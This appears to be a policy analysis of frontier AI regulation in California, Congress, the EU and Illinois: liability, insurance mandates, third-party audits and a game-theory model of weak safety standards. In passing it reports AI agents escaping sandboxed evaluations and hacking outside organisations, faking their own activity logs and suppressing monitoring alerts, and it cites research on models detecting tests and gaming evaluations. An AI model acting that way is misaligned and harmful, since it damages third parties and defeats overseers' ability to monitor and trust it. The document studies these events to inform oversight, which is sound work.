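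This complaint is fair for AI regulation in general but less persuasive for catastrophic risk, where the most capable models are the main worry. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations but drops liability. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that the law became weaker after technology companies lobbied against it.

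### Would it have covered the Hugging Face breach?

In September 2026 Wiener said that Newsom should have chosen the original bill (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The text of SB 1047 supports him on reporting, but much less on prevention.

Developers would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any incident that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm" in one of four ways. The breach fits two of them, a model autonomously doing something no user requested and a critical failure of technical or administrative controls. The reporting duty would have applied even if nobody was hurt, and it had no exception for evaluations. OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the breach revealed a risk without increasing it, but that would have been a hard case to make after some 700 agents had attacked another company.

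The state would have learned little from a report in July, because OpenAI made its models' involvement public within days. The May incident, in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, is a better example for Wiener. On the same reading of the bill, OpenAI would have had to report that incident within 72 hours of learning about it. If the company learned of it at the time, California would have had a warning about two months before the breach.

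As for preventing the breach, SB 1047 required developers to put safeguards in place before using a model, and banned uses that posed an unreasonable risk. Neither provision covered use solely for training or "reasonable evaluation", and OpenAI was running an evaluation. The attorney general could have argued that it is unreasonable to test hacking ability with the filters off in a sandbox that the agents can leave. A court might have agreed, but the operative provisions give no test for whether an evaluation is reasonable.

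The general duty of care had no such exception, but it concerned critical harms, so the state would have had to show that the test risked something far worse than what happened. The shutdown requirement also applied during testing, but OpenAI traced the attack to its own models too late for a switch to help. The threat of larger penalties might have made the company more careful, but nothing in the bill would clearly have stopped the test.

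### The bills before Congress

House members had already proposed some of SB 1047's ideas when Wiener won a seat in Congress in November. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to be able to shut down, throttle or suspend their models. The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

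The duty of care came back in Senate negotiations. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Senate aide and a lobbyist who said the commerce secretary might get the power to request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models.

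Under this proposal, the secretary would make many of the judgments that a jury makes in a negligence case. The government could step in before any damage occurred, but the secretary would have to decide which steps are reasonable, a question that liability was supposed to leave to developers. The override could also do harm by leaving developers with fewer effective duties than they have under state law, if the secretary rarely asked for proof.

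Other proposals would create new grounds for lawsuits. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in early October. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. Anyone who knowingly ran an agent that recklessly caused hacking damage would also be liable.

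OpenAI was measuring its models' abilities in July, so it could hardly have denied knowing about them. But a law that bases liability on what a developer knew could discourage testing, as SB 53's reporting rules might. The phrase "had reason to know" lessens this problem because it makes ignorance a weaker defence.

On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan released the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). This matters because most victims of a catastrophe would not be the developer's customers. The bill was still a draft when she released it (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

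Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin had already introduced a broader bill, the AI LEAD Act, in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products, so that people could sue over them as they can over a defective toy, according to Hawley's office in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (2025). The National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) lists defective design, failure to warn, breach of warranty and strict liability as possible grounds for claims.

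In April 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would instead limit when people can sue developers over disasters such as 100 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that a developer would be protected if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. Developers who were careless but not reckless would then be safer from lawsuits than they are under ordinary negligence law, so the bill could increase risk. OpenAI's support suggests that the company takes the prospect of being sued seriously, but we can't tell from it whether that prospect makes the company more careful.

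The bipartisan Senate talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Trump remains hostile to new restrictions, and the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) calls the scope and timing of any laws uncertain. In early December there was still no consensus on what a final bill should contain or whether it should override state laws, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). AP's list of leading proposals includes safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting and kill switches, but not liability. However, Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, has called for AI liability rules, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues'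 *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

### When the harm is larger than the company

The main objection to liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of happening and would do $1 trillion of damage, but the developer can pay at most $100 billion. A $2 billion precaution that cut the probability to 0.5% would reduce expected damage by $5 billion but the developer's expected liability by only $500 million, so liability alone would not make the precaution worth its cost to the developer.

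| | Without the precaution | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to society | $10 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Developer's expected payments | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |

Spending $2 billion would gain society $5 billion but save the developer only $0.5 billion, so the developer declines. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof because a court can order it to pay far more than anyone could collect from it.

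More generally, let *A* be the most that the developer can pay, *c* the cost of the precaution and *d* the reduction in probability. When the harm exceeds *A*, the precaution is worth buying for the developer only if

*d* × *A* > *c*.

Here *A* would have to exceed $2 billion ÷ 0.005, or $400 billion. Liability still helps below that level, because the developer would buy the same reduction in risk at any price under $0.5 billion. It would refuse at prices between $0.5 billion and $5 billion, even though society would benefit from the purchase. The developer's limited means would make no difference if the harm were $100 billion or less. But it would take no more care to avoid a $100 trillion harm than a $1 trillion one.

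These figures are for strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that takes the precaution counts as careful and owes nothing, so it saves the full $1 billion in expected payments. It still declines the precaution, but it would now need only $200 billion in assets to accept. Negligence therefore gives twice the incentive in this example, provided that the court can recognise the precaution as the one a careful developer would take. Strict liability doesn't require that knowledge.

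Criminal penalties are one way around the limit, since an executive can go to prison even if the company has little money left. Murphy says his bill with Hawley would force company heads to develop AI responsibly or face prison. But prison and damages both require a working court, and nobody could bring a case after a catastrophe that killed most people or left AI systems in control. For such a catastrophe, only enforcement beforehand, such as SB 1047's court orders and penalties for imminent threats, could have any effect.

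### Proving the case

Even after a smaller disaster, the victims have to show who caused it. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) points out that responsibility may be divided among the company that made the model, the cloud provider, the business that customised an agent and the user who gave it a task. Responsibility is harder to divide for open models, which anyone can download and run. In the example above, if victims had only a 50% chance of proving their case, the precaution would save the developer $0.25 billion under strict liability, and *A* would have to exceed $800 billion before the developer bought it.

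The evidence may also be poor, as it was in July, when agents faked parts of their own activity logs. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it, but this duty applied only before the model's release or ordinary use.

Under a negligence standard, jurors have to decide whether the developer should have taken a precaution whose value experts dispute. They might excuse a reckless company because its rivals took the same risks, or blame a careful one because they know that harm followed. If developers can't predict which precautions will satisfy a jury, they have less reason to pay for any particular one.

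The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, avoids this problem by making frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm. According to the institute's summary (2026), victims would not have to prove a defect, and a developer could not defend itself by saying that its AI model had acted on its own. Victims would still have to show that the model caused the harm, and the developer could still run out of money.

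### Insurance as a form of regulation

The usual remedy for judgment-proof companies is to make them buy insurance. Suppose the developer must hold $500 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the insurer's expected payout. The premium is 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, without the precaution and $2.5 billion with it. Spending $2 billion on the precaution now saves the developer $2.5 billion in premiums, so it takes the precaution.

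But insurance can make people careless because somebody else pays for their accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. If the insurer couldn't tell a careful developer from a careless one, it would charge both the same premium, and the precaution would save the developer nothing. Even the $0.5 billion incentive from liability alone would be gone, so a badly designed insurance requirement could leave the public in more danger than no requirement.

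*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which did not fund the research but may have an interest in the answer. He describes a long-running dispute among legal scholars. Proponents of regulation by insurance have documented insurers that enforced private safety codes, audited their customers, paid for safety research and even lobbied for stricter regulation. Critics have documented insurers that underpriced risk to win market share, failed to coordinate with one another, and encouraged customers to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability.

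Trout argues that insurers can add little when customers and competitors already punish a company for its accidents, as often happens with small risks and faulty products. They can add more when rare disasters strike people outside the market, because companies tend to neglect those risks. Whether they do depends on the kind of risk, policyholder and insurer, and on how the insurance market works.

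He sees a lot of potential in frontier AI. Developers are racing for market share, and their founders tend to be overconfident. Each company pays for its own safety research while its rivals share the benefits, so they all do too little of it. He doesn't expect the insurance market to correct this by itself.

Trout therefore proposes a narrow insurance mandate, covering only a few major developers and only the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies usually exclude. It would encourage these developers to form one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. It would also bar pure captives, where a company insures itself through a subsidiary and the risk stays within the firm.

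A single insurer has no rivals to undercut, which would remove one cause of underpricing. Members of a mutual also pay for one another's disasters, so each has a reason to insist that the others take care. But the arrangement might be hard to get through Congress. In MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, Hawley rejects proposals that would let AI companies collaborate or write the industry's rules.

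A mutual also doesn't create much new money. Four developers that could each pay $100 billion could together cover $400 billion, the break-even point in the example, but only by pledging everything they own. No insurer could compensate anyone after a catastrophe that left no survivors. A mutual could still inspect developers beforehand and charge the careless ones more, which may be the more useful part of Trout's proposal.

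### What somebody still has to know

To price a policy, an insurer needs some idea of how likely a catastrophe is and how far each precaution reduces that likelihood. Insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate either. Trout addresses this objection and collects case studies of insurers pricing cyber, pandemic, nuclear and terrorism risks. These cases may show that insurers can set a price with little data, but a discount for the wrong precaution would pay developers to do something useless. Legislators would also have to choose the amount of cover, and in the example, $300 billion would be too little to change the developer's decision.

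The developer also has to believe in the danger. If it thought the chance of catastrophe was 0.1% rather than 1%, halving the risk would seem worth only $50 million, and the developer would turn down many precautions it could easily afford.

Strict liability has the advantage that a developer that knows of no effective precaution can still reduce its expected payments by training fewer dangerous models or releasing them later. The developer's limited means weaken this incentive too. In the example, it expects to pay $1 billion if it goes ahead without the precaution, so it will go ahead whenever it expects to earn more than that from the model, even though the total expected harm is $10 billion.

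## Outside inspection of developers in the EU and Illinois

California's transparency law leaves developers to report on themselves, and liability leaves them to choose their own precautions. Another approach is outside inspection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), from the group Newsom convened after his veto, took "trust but verify" as its motto, and ARI quotes its warning that transparency is insufficient without independent verification. California dropped the audits it had planned from 2030 to meet opponents' concerns, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025), but the European Union and Illinois adopted outside inspection. An inspector has to know more than a clerk who files reports, though how much more depends on what the law requires the inspector to judge.

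### What the EU can demand

The EU AI Act puts special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means models that are among the most capable and could do large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, but the developer can contest this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model below the EU threshold because of its abilities or number of users.

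Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Most of the detail on how to do this is in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that developers can sign to show how they comply. Signatories write a safety framework and report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. They also have independent evaluators test their models, unless they can show that a model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

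These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The breach at Hugging Face happened between those dates, when OpenAI already had the duties but could not yet be fined for neglecting them. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict a model or take it off the EU market. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $600 million, while SB 53 caps fines at $1 million.

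### Four months of questions

On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, later said the Office had asked the largest companies which outside experts tested their models and how they monitored models already on the market. On 6 November the Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and which had happened in Europe.

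In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen explained why the Commission questioned the two companies a second time. They had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A stricter duty to report can't fix that, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed, but an inspector who examines the logs might find what the company missed.

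In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the matter as the law's first real test, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, described an investigation whose legal basis lawyers dispute. *EU will offenbar formelle Untersuchungen gegen OpenAI und Anthropic einleiten* reports a more cautious account from the Commission, whose spokesperson said it had so far only sent requests for information and was studying the answers. The answers arrived on 24 November. KultureGeek, citing Bloomberg, expects a formal investigation to open in December or January and notes that the Commission has not yet penalised anybody.

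The legal dispute is about when the Act begins to apply. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and OpenAI's models were in a test. A Commission official told reporters that the Office would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico expects this broad reading to end up in court.

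If the official is right, the Commission can punish an escape from a sandbox but has no say over the sandbox beforehand. Bloomberg's account suggests a more useful theory, in which the incidents would count as evidence that the company assessed risk poorly. The text of Article 55 gives this theory some support, because it covers risks from a model's development as well as its use. The theory would let officials ask about containment before an escape, but no court has tested it yet.

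So far, little public evidence shows that the Act has changed anyone's conduct. OpenAI and Anthropic did report incidents to Brussels, whereas SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July breach to California. The laws differ in this respect, although both companies also told the public. The Commission has asked how they changed their risk assessments after the summer. Even if the changes were large, it will be hard to tell whether the Act, the lawsuits or embarrassment caused them.

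### Illinois and the yearly audit

Illinois passed Senate Bill 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the house and 52 to 5 in the senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Most of the act follows California's and New York's laws, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, thinks the three laws look like an intentionally coordinated set. All three use California's thresholds for computation and revenue. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) and calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow.

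Only Illinois adds an audit. From 1 January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent auditor once a year. The law firm Latham & Watkins sets out the terms in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The auditor must have people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials reasonably necessary for the job, but the developer can keep them on its premises and restrict note-taking.

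The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it deviated and why, and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report, from which it may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The state's emergency agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full text, although the developer must keep it. So the officials who could act on a bad audit may not see its most serious findings. The penalties are also small, at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

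Nobody will know how well this works for some time. The requirement for a safety framework also starts only in 2028, and the state's first public report on incidents is due in 2029, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates to qualify as auditors in the short term, because accountants lack expertise in AI safety and AI researchers often lack auditing experience.

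California took a different approach to the shortage in September 2026, with laws on registering AI auditors. A register helps a state find out who does this work, but it doesn't make anyone hire an auditor.

### Which models anyone inspects

A compute threshold is a guess about which models are dangerous, but it is practical. A developer knows roughly how much computation a training run will use before it starts, and an official can check the figure without a theory of what makes a model dangerous. The most capable models at any given time have also tended to use the most computation, so a threshold is quite good at identifying the companies that will reach a new dangerous ability first.

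It is worse at catching those who come later. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. If *C*₀ is the computation a certain ability needs today, then after *t* months it needs

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ × 2^(−*t*/8).

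An ability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations now would take 10²⁶ in 16 months and less after that, so it would fall outside all three state laws. After another 27 months or so, it would fall below the EU's threshold too. By then, a company with less than $500 million in revenue might well be able to afford it, and its revenue would also exempt it from the states' heavier duties.

The opposite error is to catch models that are no longer remarkable. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) recounts complaints that a fixed threshold burdens ordinary development and that it misses smaller models trained more efficiently. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a little below most estimates of the compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and dozens of models have since passed it. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) describes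 the same dilemma and recommends a definition that changes with the technology. Missing a dangerous model is the worse mistake, because it defeats the purpose of the threshold, while including a harmless one mostly wastes money. This favours a low threshold, provided that officials can exempt models above it that turn out not to matter and add models below it that do, as the EU's presumption allows.

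The state laws count the computation used to train a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but not the computation it uses when it runs. In July, OpenAI's agents were dangerous partly because hundreds of them worked together, which a count of training operations doesn't reflect.

An official also cannot tell from size whether a model is on the market or used only inside the company. The state laws cover models used only internally, at least in that a company's framework must address the risks of such use. The EU's rules depend much more on whether a model reaches the market. A developer that kept its strongest model in-house could argue that those rules did not cover it, even though a model used in-house may help build its successor with few outsiders watching.

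### What developers have already promised

The largest developers may already allow outside inspection by the time the first Illinois audits begin. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and the Baker McKenzie lawyer Jonathan Tam counts it among the administration's industry-led safeguards.

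Two weeks earlier, Amodei had gone further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match this, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could be a better check than a yearly auditor, who would probably learn of an incident like the July attack, which lasted about three days, months after it happened.

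The Illinois audit adds little to this baseline at first, but a developer can't call it off. OpenAI set the limits of the outside investigation into the July breach, and a developer hosting an embedded evaluator can likewise restrict the evaluator's work when questions become uncomfortable. The Illinois auditor, however, has a legal right to the necessary materials. The law also covers large developers that never signed the Accord, or that sign it and later stop participating.

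### Auditors who tell the truth

Companies usually choose and pay their own outside auditors and evaluators. The best test of how this affects honesty comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year randomized trial run with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Gujarat already required yearly audits of plants with a high potential for pollution. The state certified the auditors, but each plant chose and paid its own.

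The trial covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. In the reformed system, each plant got a randomly assigned auditor, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover the cost of actually taking measurements. Independent technical staff repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, and in the second year auditors earned more if their figures agreed with these checks.

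Under the old system, auditors reported readings that clustered just below the legal limits. They reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the reformed system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then polluted less than under the old system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

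This is unusually good evidence because random assignment means the result comes from the reform rather than from some difference between the plants. We can't tell which part of the reform mattered most, since every plant in the new system got the whole package. False reports fell by far more than pollution did, which shows that more truthful reporting is not the same as cleaner air. In a second experiment, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), the same four economists doubled the rate of government inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat. Compliance rose only slightly, apparently because the extra visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits to plants the inspectors chose themselves.

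The Illinois audit resembles the system that failed in Gujarat in one important way.

| | Who picks the inspector | Who pays | Who checks the inspector's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The plant | The plant | Nobody routinely |
| Gujarat, reformed system | Random assignment | A central fund | Independent staff, at a random sample of plants |
| Illinois from 2028 | The developer | The developer | The state, from a redacted report |
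| Evaluation by the EU's AI Office | The AI Office | The Commission | The courts, if the developer appeals |

Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. A state register can't be expected to fix this, since certification didn't prevent the problem in Gujarat. A fairly cheap remedy would be for the state's emergency agency to collect the audit fees, appoint the auditors and have a second team repeat some of their work. Morrison Foerster notes that large developers must already pay a share of the agency's administrative costs, so it could collect audit fees in the same way. Assigning auditors at random would protect less than it did in Gujarat, because with only a few qualified firms and perhaps half a dozen developers, the same auditors and developers would keep meeting.

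### Checking a promise and checking a danger

In Gujarat, a second engineer could climb the same chimney and find out whether the first had lied. With frontier models, a second inspector can check the first one's answers to some questions but not to others.

Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing each model for its ability to help someone make a pathogen, and to adding safeguards if the model scores above 60%. An auditor can check whether the company ran the test, recorded the true score and added the safeguards. This compliance audit requires access and honesty more than scientific insight. To audit safety, the auditor would have to determine whether the test predicts how much the model would help a real attacker, why the threshold is 60%, and whether the safeguards would stop someone determined. There are no settled methods for answering these questions.

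Illinois mostly requires auditors to check compliance. The statute, as DLA Piper quotes it, requires an audit of compliance with its section on safety frameworks, while Latham & Watkins reads the audit as covering the whole Act. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), from the law firm Cooley, describes a broader audit, in which auditors would verify that precautions reduce risk. If the narrower readings prevail, a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

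Even so, a compliance audit could catch important problems, such as the suppressed monitoring alerts that OpenAI reported in October. If a developer's framework promises monitoring, an auditor can test whether the alerts arrive. Several of the failures of 2026 involved basic containment and monitoring, and auditors can find a problem like an open network connection without a theory of machine intelligence.

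The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July 2026, would go further by having government-licensed verifiers assess the "adequacy" of a developer's framework and governance (Office of Rep. Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Congress's own auditors would report every year on whether the verifiers remain independent of the industry, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. This deals sensibly with the verifiers' incentives, but they also need a standard for certifying adequacy. The Center for American Entrepreneurship, which speaks for startups, warns in *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* that audits without a trusted evaluation framework could be inconsistent or even meaningless. The Center is criticizing Illinois, but its objection applies better to the federal bill.

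### Why models are hard to test

Some of the difficulty is statistical. If a model behaves badly with probability *p* in each independent run, the chance of seeing no bad behaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives *p* close to 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, an auditor can be fairly confident only that the model misbehaves less than once in 1,000 runs. A popular model may run many millions of times a day, so a rate that low could still mean thousands of incidents a day.

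The calculation also assumes that the test resembles real use, but a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), gave models transcripts and asked whether each came from a test. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the human comparison group scored 0.92. Models have become much more capable since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass the 3,000 runs, and the auditor's figure would then be poor evidence of how the model behaves in real use.

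Developers can exploit tests too. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator who sees only a model's behaviour and wants to admit every provider that meets a requirement and keep out every provider that breaks it. The regulator charges an entry fee *C* and offers licences whose earnings depend on how the model performs. A provider enters if it expects to earn more than *C*.

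Suppose the requirement is to refuse more than 90% of dangerous requests in biology and more than 90% in hacking. Model A refuses 85% and 100%, and model B refuses 100% and 85%, so each fails one test. A provider that sends half of its requests at random to each model refuses 92.5% in both subjects and passes, without having improved either model. No licence can separate this provider from the two failures, because its expected earnings are simply the average of theirs:

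*E*(mixture) = ½ *E*(A) + ½ *E*(B).

If the expected earnings of A and B are each no more than *C*, so are those of the mixture, and the regulator shuts out a provider that meets the requirement. The regulator can let that provider in only by making entry profitable for A or B. The paper proves that perfect screening is possible only when any random mixture of failing models also fails. Checklists of several criteria usually don't meet this condition. A stricter regulator can still ban the mixtures, but this would also exclude some legitimate providers.

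The proof assumes providers that care only about expected profit, and the experiments concern fairness and misleading patterns in data rather than catastrophes. Still, the proof gives a reason to prefer inspectors who can look inside a developer's systems. An Illinois auditor, or an AI Office expert with access to them, could see that the developer was mixing two models that each fail.

### Inspections that add risk

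A law that requires more outside testing of dangerous abilities creates more places where people run powerful models with the safeguards off, and such testing has already gone wrong. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its model was supposed to attack a simulated network. A misconfiguration at Irregular, Anthropic's testing partner, gave the model real internet access, and it broke into the systems of three organisations, according to KultureGeek. Virkkunen included independent model evaluators in her list of those who had lost control of agents.

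This is an identifiable way that inspection can raise risk, and it did limited damage in 2026. It is also much easier to control than most of the dangers inspectors look for. A regulator can set rules for the test environment, or keep testing on the developer's premises, where one secure facility can serve every evaluator. Illinois lets developers require that auditors review documents on the premises, but an auditor who only reads documents isn't running the model.

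Audits could also make companies write less down. Cooley warns its clients that an audit report may become a roadmap for regulators and evidence in lawsuits, and advises them to review the role of legal privilege. A company that takes this advice too far might stop recording doubts about its own models, and its engineers would then know less about the risks. The requirement to give auditors the necessary materials wouldn't prevent this, because it applies only to materials that exist.

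A clean audit might reassure customers and officials more than it should, especially if few of them know that it covered compliance and not safety. In Gujarat, the false certificates hid pollution that was there anyway. An AI certificate could do more harm if a government relied on it to allow a release it would otherwise have stopped. Illinois gives nobody the power to stop a release, so no official there can wrongly allow one because of an audit.

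## A weak safety standard that lowers safety: a game-theory model

The laws described so far don't set a measurable level of safety that an AI product must reach. California's November recommendations would have the state set baseline standards, and a legislature that doesn't know the right level might start low. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) presents a mathematical model in which a standard below what companies already achieve can make the final product less safe, an effect called backfiring. Without this result, the worst outcome of such a standard would seem to be some wasted paperwork.

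### Two companies and one product

A generalist builds a general-purpose AI model, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use. In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer gives the example of software that summarises doctors' notes. The generalist chooses the training and general safeguards, and the specialist then adds clinical testing, human review and error monitoring.

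The simplest version of the model measures safety with a single number. The generalist brings the product to a safety level *b*₀, and the specialist raises it to *b*₁. The finished product earns revenue of *r* × *b*₁, so customers pay more for a safer one. The generalist receives a share *d* of the revenue and the specialist gets the rest. Each company pays for its own safety work, and doubling the work costs four times as much. The two companies therefore earn

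generalist: *d* × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₀ × *b*₀²

specialist: (1 − *d*) × *r* × *b*₁ − *c*₁ × (*b*₁ − *b*₀)²

where *c*₀ and *c*₁ set how expensive safety work is for each of them.

Suppose *r*, *c*₀ and *c*₁ all equal 1 and the companies split the revenue equally. The specialist, which moves last, gets half a unit of revenue for each unit of safety it adds, so it adds safety until the next bit would cost more than it brings in. It stops at 0.25, whatever the generalist did. The generalist faces the same trade-off and also adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each company receives 0.25 in revenue, spends 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

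The generalist could also invest nothing and leave all the safety work to the specialist, but it would earn less than it does by investing. The specialist would still add only 0.25, and the generalist's share of the smaller revenue would be 0.125.

### How a floor of 0.4 backfires

Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product, which already reaches 0.5, to reach at least 0.4, and requires nothing of the generalist. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist must now reach 0.4 or leave the market, whereas before it would have stopped at 0.25. Reaching 0.4 costs it 0.16 and brings in 0.2, so it stays, with a profit of 0.04. The generalist collects 0.2 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore stops investing, and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

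Under the rule, the specialist does 0.15 more safety work than before and the generalist does 0.25 less. An official who looked only at the specialist would think it had responded well.

By the same reasoning, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to the level of the floor. If the floor is *t*, a generalist that invests nothing earns *t*/2, which is more than 0.1875 when *t* is above 0.375. The specialist earns *t*/2 − *t*², which is positive when *t* is below 0.5. The loss of safety is largest just above 0.375, where it is about a quarter of the original level. Floors below 0.375 don't change safety, because the generalist still earns more by investing 0.25.

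The range of floors that lower safety depends on how the companies divide the revenue. With the other numbers unchanged, a generalist that gets 10% of the revenue stops investing only if the floor is above 0.475. One that gets 80% cuts back once the floor reaches about 0.3, because it was doing most of the safety work and has more to save. The problem is therefore worse if a few large developers can dictate terms to many small customers.

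Laufer and colleagues prove that backfiring doesn't depend on these numbers. As long as costs rise with the square of the effort and both companies get some of the revenue, at least one floor below the unregulated level will make the product less safe when it applies only to the specialist. In a later version, they let the companies invest in performance as well as safety, and the result still holds if the market would lead each company to invest in both.

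In the model, a minimum safety standard for the generalist alone never lowers safety, but minimums for both companies can if the generalist's is too low. Suppose the specialist's product must reach a safety level of 0.4 and the generalist must contribute at least 0.1. The generalist then earns 0.19 by contributing only 0.1, slightly more than the 0.1875 it would earn without cutting back, so it cuts back. A minimum of 0.15 would prevent this, because cutting back to 0.15 would earn it only 0.1775.

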